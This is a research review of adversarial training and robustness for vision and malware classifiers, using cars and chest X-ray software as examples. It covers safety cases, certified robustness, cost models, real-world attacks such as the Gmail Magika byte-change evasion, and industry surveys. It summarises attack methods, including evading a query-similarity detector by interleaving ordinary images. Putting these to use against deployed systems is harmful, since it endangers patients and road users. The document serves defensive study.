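### Harm in the whole system

Robust accuracy measures how well a single network classifies individual images under attack. The risk of injury also depends on the rest of the system, such as whether a car checks a sign against its map or a radiologist also reads the scan. A fragile network with good safeguards may do less harm than a robust one without them.

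Regulators have learned this in other industries. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) discusses the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers. Critics later said the US offshore rules dealt with individual risk factors but neglected how equipment and operators interact. The parallel is loose because nobody attacked the rig, but an attacker has good reason to look for weak points between components that each passed inspection.

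### Adversarial training inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually starts with a main claim, breaks that into smaller claims through argument, and gives evidence for each one.

Take a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. Its maker claims that somebody who can alter images on the hospital's network is unlikely to harm a patient by making the program miss one. Three smaller claims support this:

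| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few altered scans reach the program. | The scanner signs each image, and the program rejects images with a bad signature. | A break-in test of the hospital's network |
| The program still finds most collapsed lungs in the altered scans that do get through. | The maker trained it against small pixel changes, and testers who knew this rarely fooled it. | Attack results for the released version; the training record |
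| A radiologist catches most of the remaining misses in time. | Radiologists read every scan, whatever the program reports. | Reading times from a hospital trial |

Adversarial training appears once, in the second row, and the attack results matter more than the training record. Penny and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, which concerns the product itself, from backing evidence, which gives reasons to trust the direct evidence. The training record is backing evidence because it helps explain why the program might also resist attacks on untested scans. Without the attack results, the claim would have almost no support. The maker could also replace adversarial training with another defence without changing the claim.

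The maker should also write down doubts about its argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these "defeaters" and treats an argument as incomplete while any are unresolved. One defeater might be that the testers changed pixel values but never rotated a scan. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison with benchmarks as a separate type of evidence from testing. A good CIFAR-10 score would be weak evidence of that type for a program that reads X-rays.

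The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. The draft air traffic rules had five levels of rigour, and the higher ones called for a second, independent argument because a single source of evidence may not be enough. Testing, for example, convincingly supports claims of up to about 100,000 hours between failures, but not much longer. In the X-ray example, the signature check provides some of this independence.

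### Proof by randomised smoothing

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) point out a logical weakness in attack results. No single adversarial example can refute a claim of 50 per cent robust accuracy, because the claim already allows for failures. A certificate covers every permitted change to an image, so one counterexample would disprove it.

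For large networks, the best-known way to get certificates is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much it guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary network, and returns the class with the most votes. The developer trains the network on noisy pictures so that it can handle the copies, but the guarantee comes from the vote. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise alone gives poor protection.

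Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the winning class's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. The answer cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the model classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies of an X-ray as "collapsed lung" and 10 per cent as "normal". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could move a single pixel value by 64 per cent of its range, or 100 values by about 16 brightness steps each, without changing the answer.

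The proof works because the noisy copies of the altered picture largely overlap with those of the original. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, out of all those that give 90 per cent of the original copies to "collapsed lung", would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the picture by δ. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the move. Its share of votes for the original answer becomes

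$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a change of size 0.3, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent, where the answer can flip, at a size of 0.64. Every other network does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works inside.

The program has to estimate the true vote shares. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet, this took 110 seconds per picture on one graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer for 12 per cent of pictures. Even that speed, about seven pictures a second, is slow for a car. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie so that the program gives no answer.

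The guarantees were also modest. At a radius of 0.5, the program correctly classified 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures with a certificate, and 67 per cent when there was no attack. At a radius of 3, the certified figure was 12 per cent. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture.

### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If someone alters an X-ray before it reaches the program, the program may certify the altered scan as "normal". Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every picture the same answer, so all its answers are certified.

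A certificate may also guarantee little protection when changes are measured in a different way. Cullen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels guarantees protection against changing every pixel value by only about 0.4 brightness steps, while the ImageNet leaderboard allows attackers four. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations. The researchers fear "security theater", in which a company sees the word "guaranteed" and neglects its other defences. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to search for attacks more efficiently.

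They acknowledge the reply that partial protection is still protection. Their criticism is strong against a product label that reads "certified robust" but much weaker against a certificate in a safety case, where the claim it supports has to state the radius, the distance measure and who might have altered the image beforehand.

Certificates also vary from one training run to the next. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks, differing only in their seed, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and another ten to spot frost in pictures of Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, for up to five minutes per picture to try to prove that each network's answers on 100 test pictures were stable.

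| Pictures | Budget (largest change to a pixel) | Spread in accuracy | Mean share of pictures proved stable | Spread in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.007 | 0.057 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The spreads are standard deviations at the budget where certified robustness varied most. Le and Cao compared them with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals.

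That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ten networks had ordinary training and the 11 papers were about methods designed to improve certification. Accuracy was also bound to vary little, since Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set score. Robust training may well make the results more consistent. Most variants in Pan and Yao's benchmark differed by less than a point across seeds under AutoAttack, although that measures resistance to attacks, not provable robustness. Still, a certificate for one network is clearly weak evidence about another trained the same way. A maker that retrains its product needs new certificates, and Penny and colleagues' draft rules already required all evidence to come from a known version of the software.

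### Who can check a result

Defenders of a named method reply that someone has to check compliance. The Transportation Research Board notes that inspectors can easily monitor prescribed actions, but required outcomes can be hard to verify. An assessor with little training in machine learning can read the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget from a training record. Properly checking a claim of 70 per cent robust accuracy may require the assessor to invent an attack for that particular defence. Penny and colleagues found that some contractors also struggled to write convincing safety arguments, and expected the change to take years.

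The law professor Cary Coglianese gives the standard warning about certifying results alone in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests but emitted up to 40 times the assumed amount of pollution on the road. Regulators found out only after a small non-profit group paid for road tests of two cars. Early American airbags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but killed children and smaller adults. A network that hides its gradients can likewise pass a weak attack test, even if its maker never meant to cheat.

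A results rule may also leave makers less freedom than it appears to. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US Office of Management and Budget's view that it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call something a performance standard if only one method can meet it. If a regulator set a high pass mark under AutoAttack today, makers would probably all have to use adversarial training anyway.

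The record from other industries also does not clearly support either side. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* says the case for judging results is largely theoretical, and Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, reached no definite conclusion on whether evidence favours setting goals or prescribing methods.

For faint digital changes, the difference in expertise is smaller than the reply suggests. An assessor with access to the model could run AutoAttack, which exposed the ELLE failure that ten-step PGD almost missed. Stickers on signs and new kinds of defence have no equally simple test, so an assessor who cannot build a good attack would have to hire someone who can.

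## The case that most products do not need it

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies do not need models that resist altered inputs. This questions a premise of the debate over whether to prescribe a method or a result. They advise companies to make their models as accurate as possible and to manage attackers by other means, such as limiting who can use the model. Their argument concerns an average company, perhaps one that filters spam or screens loan applications, so it needs checking before anyone applies it to a car or a scanner.

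### The cost model

Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model and from a robust one. The comparison needs five quantities:

- A, the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered inputs
- p, the share of all inputs that an attacker has altered
- z, the accuracy that the robust model gives up
- c_n, the cost of an ordinary error
- c_a, the cost of an error that an attacker causes

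They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks have no effect on the robust one, which is right with probability A − z whether or not someone has altered the input. The expected costs per prediction are then

$$C_{\text{ordinary}} = c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p$$

$$C_{\text{robust}} = (1-A+z)\,\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big)$$

The robust model makes extra errors on unaltered inputs, which cost c_n(1−p)z. On altered inputs it saves c_a·p(A−z). Setting these two amounts equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

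$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attackers alter 1 per cent of inputs. The robust model may lose at most 0.95 points, so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Other values give very different answers for the same ordinary model:

| Share of inputs attacked | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
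|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.0001 points |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.095 points |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 8.6 points |

Robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard lose about 8 points of clean accuracy on average, so using one would be justified in only two of these rows. In both, multiplying the attacked share by the relative cost gives 0.1. When attacks are rare, whether a robust model is justified depends almost entirely on the result of that multiplication.

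For a car, an error caused by an attack could plausibly be 100,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Misreading a sign in a single video frame usually does no harm, because the car sees the sign again a fraction of a second later, but an attack that works on many frames in a row could cause a crash. In diagnosis the ratio is probably much closer to 1, since a missed cancer does much the same harm whether an attacker or a poor image caused it.

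### Checking the printed equations

Two of the paper's equations contain misprints, which also appear in Raff and colleagues' 2023 preprint. Equation 2 reads

$$p\,c_a z + c_n = p\,(c_a A + c_n z)$$

The second term on the left should be c_n·z. As printed, equal costs would give pA = 1, which would require a perfect model and an attack on every input. The next line of the paper gives the correct result, Ap = z.

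Equation 3 adds D_R, the extra cost of training a robust model. It has a minus sign before c_a·p on the robust side, which would mean that errors on attacked inputs lower the robust model's cost. With a plus sign instead, setting the two costs equal gives c_n = D_R / (Ap − z), which matches the paper's result. The paper also says the "numerator" is always below 1, which must be a mistake for "denominator".

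Raff and colleagues make a more important mistake in interpreting their formula. They conclude that robust models help most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but the formula implies the opposite. The saving on attacked inputs, c_a·p(A−z), grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, A, because an attack can cause fewer new errors in a model that is already wrong half the time.

D_R must also be a cost per prediction. Suppose A is 95 per cent, p is 1 per cent, the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy and every error costs $10. The robust model saves 4.5 cents per prediction, so the savings cover an extra training cost of $450,000 after 10 million predictions. For a widely used product, the lost accuracy usually matters more than the extra training cost.

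Raff and colleagues probably also overstate how much computation robust training needs. Citing Mądry and colleagues, they write that it can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much as ordinary training. For a network of the same size, training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, and Shafahi and colleagues' variant adds almost no training time. The increase would reach hundreds of times only if the network were also much larger.

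Their assumption about robustness errs the other way. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without adversarial training:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | PGD (white-box) | Square Attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.47 points on unaltered pictures and raised it by 49.34 points under PGD attack. If errors on altered and unaltered pictures matter equally, it is worth using only when attackers alter more than 10.47 / (10.47 + 49.34), or 17.5 per cent, of the pictures. With perfect robustness, the threshold would have been about 11 per cent. For Square Attack, it is 21 per cent, higher than for PGD because the ordinary network already withstands many of those attacks.

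Attackers decide how often to attack, so p is not a natural frequency like the rate of fog, and no choice of numbers fixes this weakness in the argument. They may attack more once they find something that works. If one sticker fooled every car of a given model, p could jump overnight. Raff and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if a company strengthens only its other defences, and they want the company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

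### Which attacks count as realistic

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge. A grey-box attacker knows some details of the model but not all. Inversion means extracting training data or a copy of the model from its answers.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
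| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

They define a realistic attack as one with a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, and they call a robust model an important defence against it. Companies already have other effective remedies for solvable attacks. Impractical attacks require so much information that they would cost the attacker too much, and unrealistic attacks are unlikely unless the company has been negligent.

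Adversarial training defends against evasion, so the table's two lower rows matter little in deciding whether to use it. Two of the three entries in the evasion row are "realistic". The table alone therefore does not support the paper's title, and the case against robust training has to rest on the low values of p and the other available defences.

Raff and colleagues rated p in words such as "low" and "medium", which they inferred from each scenario and from "our judgment". They did not measure how often any of these attacks happens. The 2025 version, unlike the preprint, includes the caveat that the labels describe an average company and that an attack marked impractical may be a realistic concern for a particular one.

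They call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do damage, such as editing a patient's record instead of the scan. They also cite a 2021 study by Richards and colleagues, in which grey-box attackers with realistically imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attackers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found black-box attacks less effective against commercial cloud services than earlier papers had reported. But a one-in-three chance is still useful to an attacker who can try several times without getting caught.

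### Defences outside the model

To defend against evasion, Raff and colleagues suggest making the model harder to reach. A company can require a credit card or an access key before answering a query. It can also add hand-written rules that an attacker would have to satisfy in addition to fooling the model, or retrain the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working.

They also recommend having people check a random sample of predictions. This gives an upper limit for p in the cost model, the share of inputs that attackers alter. The chance that n random checks find no attack is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn = 3. So 3,000 checks without an attack show, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million checks, and the checkers must be able to recognise an attack.

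One proposed defense against poisoning is to give every training example and its label a digital signature covering both. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the company can return to an earlier copy of the data. An attacker could still tamper with an example before anyone signs it, or get hired to label data.

Eykholt and colleagues tested another defence of this kind, a detector called Blacklight that looks for attackers who are still experimenting. Most attacks send the model a series of almost identical pictures, so Blacklight compares each query with recent ones, in this test the last 50, and raises an alarm if two are too similar. It caught PGD attackers in 59 of 100 trials against the ordinary network and 93 of 100 against the adversarially trained one. With no detector running, adversarial training increased the number of queries the attack took from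 7 to about 21, so the two defences worked better together than either did alone.

An attacker can evade the detector by sending ordinary images between the adversarial ones. When they sent enough ordinary images in between, attackers almost always succeeded, though they needed many more queries and had to guess how far back the detector's memory went.

Few of these measures fit a car. Its camera has to process whatever is on the road, and requiring accounts would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a sign. A similarity alarm would go off constantly because successive video frames are nearly identical. Extra rules and random checks are more promising. A car can compare a sign with its map, and a manufacturer can have people label a sample of recorded frames. A hospital can control access more tightly because scans reach the software through its own network.

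### What attackers have done

The low values of p reflect a lack of recorded attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks, which Eykholt and colleagues list as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

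Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal also cares about working time and picks the easiest method that works.

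This is reasonable evidence about phishing, where simple tricks work, but weaker evidence about cars and scans. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it includes an incident only if someone notices and reports it. If a car crashed after misreading a doctored sign, investigators might attribute the crash to an ordinary recognition error. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

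There are also a few reported attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, three respondents (2.1 per cent) described an evasion attack and two (1.4 per cent) a poisoning attack, although some doubted that the act was deliberate. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. This was deliberate evasion, but training against faint pixel changes would probably not have stopped a convincing fake of a real face. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration.

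More recent sources do not settle the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and reports no new search. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has 68 case studies according to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, and these include researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents. Liaghati's *MITRE ATLAS* (2025) presents recent malicious attacks, some of which targeted the computer systems that host AI. Adversarial training does not protect those systems.

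### A gradient attack on Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to a reply. The researchers agree that very few criminals are known to have used gradients. They set out to find a working product where gradients would be worth an attacker's effort, and chose Gmail's scanner for malicious attachments.

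Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version, so anyone could compute its gradients. By changing 13 bytes that do not affect how a file works, researchers made Magika misidentify 90 per cent of files across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they sent themselves a malicious PDF and Gmail delivered it, though they also had to remove the file's extension and get past simpler checks.

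The attack shows that a white-box attack on a real product does not require breaking into the company's systems. In their table, Raff and colleagues mark such attacks as impractical for the average company, but a company that publishes its model, or builds on someone else's published model, gives attackers the access they need.

The choice of defence supports Raff and colleagues, though. Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on a private copy of Magika but dropped it. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 per cent when they trained against changes of 10 bytes, and below 90 per cent for 15 bytes. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded nearly every time. In the cost model with equal costs, a loss of 2 points would be worthwhile only if about 2 per cent of all attachments were attacks of this kind.

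Google now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before a retrained network processes them. Without the key, attackers cannot build a good enough substitute for the network. Even with 512 substitutes and changes of 50 bytes, they succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues don't know whether it would work on harder tasks, and they warn that an attacker with full access to the system could still defeat it.

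### Products that an attacker can buy

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some circumstances. In their eight case studies, robust methods looked most useful where thieves had already stolen data, or where a motivated attacker could take apart a product in users' hands. Their example of such a product is Cylance, an antivirus program that anyone could buy. Researchers extracted a list of signs that a file is harmless from the program, and adding text from that list to malicious files made the program accept them. Raff and colleagues saw few remedies other than a more robust model.

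A car on sale seems to meet the access half of this condition. An attacker can buy one, try to extract the model from its computer, and test stickers with no limit on queries and without alerting the manufacturer. Encryption would make extraction harder, but the attacker could still point the car's own camera at altered signs. Google's defence would also be weaker in a car, because every car would have to contain the secret key. A robotaxi company that does not sell its vehicles gives attackers less access, although they could still buy a car that uses similar software.

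It is less clear who would have a motive to attack a car's vision. Malware authors earn money by getting past antivirus programs, but few people profit when a stranger's car misreads a sign. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that the security company Upstream counted 494 incidents in the automotive sector in 2025, but that total doesn't measure how many people would bother to attack a car's vision.

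An attacker's access to the model in a hospital device depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the maker's servers, attackers can only submit scans, and the maker can limit and monitor their queries. If it runs on a hospital computer or inside a scanner, someone with a second-hand machine could study it for as long as they liked. Raff and colleagues think health institutions have so far escaped adversarial attacks because ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, gives criminals more for less effort.

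They make another exception for commercially successful suppliers whose models run inside other companies' products. They say these suppliers should assess which of their models attackers might target and make the riskiest ones robust, because one weakness can affect every customer. This exception may cover both industries, since it fits a company that sells vision software to several carmakers and one that sells the same X-ray program to hundreds of hospitals.

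## Which industries use it, and how strong the evidence is

Even on Raff and colleagues' sceptical view, suppliers of driving and diagnostic software have more reason than most companies to consider robust models, but it is hard to find out whether they use adversarial training. The main evidence, from surveys and interviews with people who build machine-learning systems, suggests that few companies defended their models against attack in the early 2020s. But these studies included very few people known to build driving or diagnostic products, and the larger surveys did not measure adversarial training.

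### Interviews from 2020 and 2023

In an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed a developer in charge of models and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 3 said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not.

Three out of 25 is 12 per cent, but with a random sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. This sample also wasn't random, and most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, banking and healthcare, where defences are probably more common than elsewhere.

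Each organisation also chose the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a sticker on a sign. (The published counts add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations.) The researchers suggest that none chose physical attacks possibly because none made anything like a car or a drone. The result is therefore not evidence about carmakers.

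Many of the security analysts assumed that popular programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted adversarial attacks. One respondent expected the cloud provider to supply robust algorithms. Surveys that only ask whether a company is protected are therefore unreliable, because some companies will answer yes when the defence they are relying on doesn't exist.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, investigated why defences against adversarial attacks were so rare. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork, for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Only one, a defence contractor, recalled a work assignment that explicitly covered such attacks.

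The interviewees' reasons were that projects were short, nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the model, and specialists were expensive. Some would have accepted lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough, but an analyst in finance thought a bank never would. Others misjudged their exposure. One engineer, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's systems.

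Many said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software they already used, but none knew of one. Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed three free toolkits for attacking one's own models in 2020. So at least for testing, the obstacle was probably a lack of awareness more than a lack of tools.

The Microsoft interviews are almost seven years old, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from freelancers. The two studies give a baseline for the early 2020s but cannot show what companies do in 2026.

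### Larger surveys of practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 people, practitioners described three evasion attacks, two of which involved autonomous vehicles. In both, image recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If they were right, the survey's only reports from driving were of ordinary failures, which call for better natural robustness.

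The researchers also counted how many of seven protective measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each respondent's organisation had. An organisation could therefore score well without training on adversarial examples. Organisations tended to score higher if someone had already circumvented their AI, if respondents expected an attack, or if their models had been in use for longer. This fits the cost model's assumption that companies pay for protection when they expect to need it, although a one-time survey can't show whether these conditions came before the protective measures.

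Respondents who thought evasion was irrelevant to them most often said outsiders could not access the model's inputs (11 replies). Ten said it did not apply to their use, and seven doubted that anyone had a motive. The most common reason might hold for a hospital's internal network, but anyone can affect a car's inputs by putting something beside the road.

Much the same team later ran a survey nearly twice as large. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. In 4.1 per cent of cases, outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. In 34.6 per cent, they had the access needed for attacks that do not require the model itself.

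Respondents also tended to allow outsiders either no queries or unlimited queries. About 37 per cent allowed none and 16 per cent set no limit, while another 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100. The team compared these answers with 11 research papers on black-box evasion, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Such attacks were possible against the around 29 per cent of respondents that allowed at least 100.

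These figures measure the opportunity for attackers, not how many companies had defences. The questions also suit online services better than cars, because an attacker can approach a car without permission to submit a query. The survey also found that 48.1 per cent of respondents fine-tuned somebody else's model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. A company that does this may not know whether the original developer trained the model on adversarial examples.

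### Studies since 2025

The most relevant survey for driving is in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025). Liao, Zhang and colleagues sent 5,200 emails to people who had contributed to related code projects on GitHub. They received 206 responses, kept the best 90 and added 10 from a pilot. Of these 100 participants, 59 worked at research institutes.

The list of seven needs drawn from the participants' answers includes effective defences against current attacks. Liao and colleagues call adversarial training "a common defense", but academics made up 84 per cent of the participants who raised attacks. This may be because engineers in industry worry less about attacks, or because GitHub is a poor place to find engineers whose employers keep their code private. Either way, people who list effective defences as an unmet need are unlikely to regard the problem as solved.

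Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. They recruited some through posters at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be much older than the paper. Five participants had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. About two thirds expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance, a worry Mink and colleagues had also heard. Kakkad and colleagues give no count of the defences participants used.

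The next table shows how little these studies cover the two industries.

| Study | Sample | Driving | Medicine | What it measured about defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | None | 5 healthcare organisations | Whether the organisation secured its models |
| *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022 | 139 people | Two replies about autonomous vehicles | 18 people in healthcare | Number of general protective measures |
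| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 people | None listed | None listed | Whether the person had implemented a defence |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 people | About 25 in the car industry | About 42 in healthcare | What outsiders could access |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | 100 people | All, mostly from research | None | What testers needed |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 people | Not stated | Not stated | Experiences and opinions |

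Even the larger numbers may include people who don't work on autonomous driving or diagnostics. Someone in the car industry may forecast sales or inspect parts, as one of Mink and colleagues' interviewees did, and someone in healthcare may never work on a diagnostic model.

### Where the claim of wide adoption comes from

Papers on driving security sometimes describe adversarial training as already widespread. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) says it "is the most widely adopted defense". A reader could easily take this to mean that carmakers have adopted it.

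The sentence opens with "Among these", referring to other techniques from the research literature: training a network to be less sensitive to its input, cleaning images before they reach the network, and defences with mathematical proofs. It cites only Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, which contains no survey of companies. Since that paper introduced the method, it could not show how many people later adopted it.

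BMW Group partly funded the research by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, but their claim about adversarial training isn't evidence about BMW's cars. The researchers work at universities and are arguing for an alternative to adversarial training. Their claim is probably true of research, where people testing a new defence usually compare it with adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues' remark that ten-step training is common practice and Liao and colleagues' phrase are also evidence only about research practice.

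### Other things called adversarial

Some apparent reports of adversarial training are about something else. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks. Kakkad and colleagues' review of defences shows the same confusion. It opens with generative adversarial networks, then lists adversarial training and PGD as separate defences, although PGD is the usual way to generate the examples for adversarial training.

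In driving, adversarial training is more likely to be confused with simulation. Liao and colleagues describe using language models to create "adversarial corner cases", meaning rare and difficult traffic situations for testing. Suppose a carmaker simulates 10,000 versions of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and retrains its software on the failures. The car may get much better at braking for pedestrians, but a printed pattern on a coat could still prevent the camera's network from detecting the person wearing it.

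### What a company's own documents could establish

The surveys and interviews do not identify respondents' employers, so they cannot show whether Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye, Nvidia, Baidu or any particular maker of diagnostic software uses adversarial training. Only the companies' own documents could show that, and different documents would prove different things.

A patent shows that a company thought of a technique and wanted to control it, but companies patent many things they never put into a product. A research paper by a company's staff shows that they tried the technique, often on public data, but the team that wrote it may have no say over what the company ships. A safety report is more closely tied to the product. Even so, a term such as "adversarial testing" needs explaining, because a company can test a system against attacks without training it to resist them. The public summaries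 that go with medical devices are even shorter, and a maker may have used adversarial training without mentioning it there.

Nasr and colleagues' paper on Gmail is a good model for such a disclosure because it names the product, reports how much adversarial training reduced accuracy, and describes what Google uses instead. It is also one of the clearest first-hand accounts of adversarial training in industry, though Google decided against the method after trying it.

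### Malware, spam, fraud, faces and language models

One would most expect to find adversarial training in security software, because its makers face paid attackers every day. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as significantly more relevant than other respondents did, but this doesn't show what they did about it. The Gmail case, also from this field, suggests that companies hesitate to use adversarial training partly because it lowers accuracy on harmless files.

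One respondent to the same survey had seen users try out different comments to learn which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then share what they learned. A company can add such comments to its training data, which resembles adversarial training. In adversarial training, though, the company would generate new attacks against its current model instead of relying on ones people have already made. Without this distinction, most spam filters would probably count as using adversarial training.

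The studies contain only scattered remarks about fraud detection and banking. A manager who worked on banking models told Mink and colleagues that ordinary security measures were probably enough. The researchers disagreed because a customer with permission to query a model can attack it without breaking in.

Face recognition has a documented history of attacks. Mink and colleagues cite criminals who got past the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate its customers. Such attacks give companies like this a strong motive to defend their models, but they don't show what defenses the companies have used.

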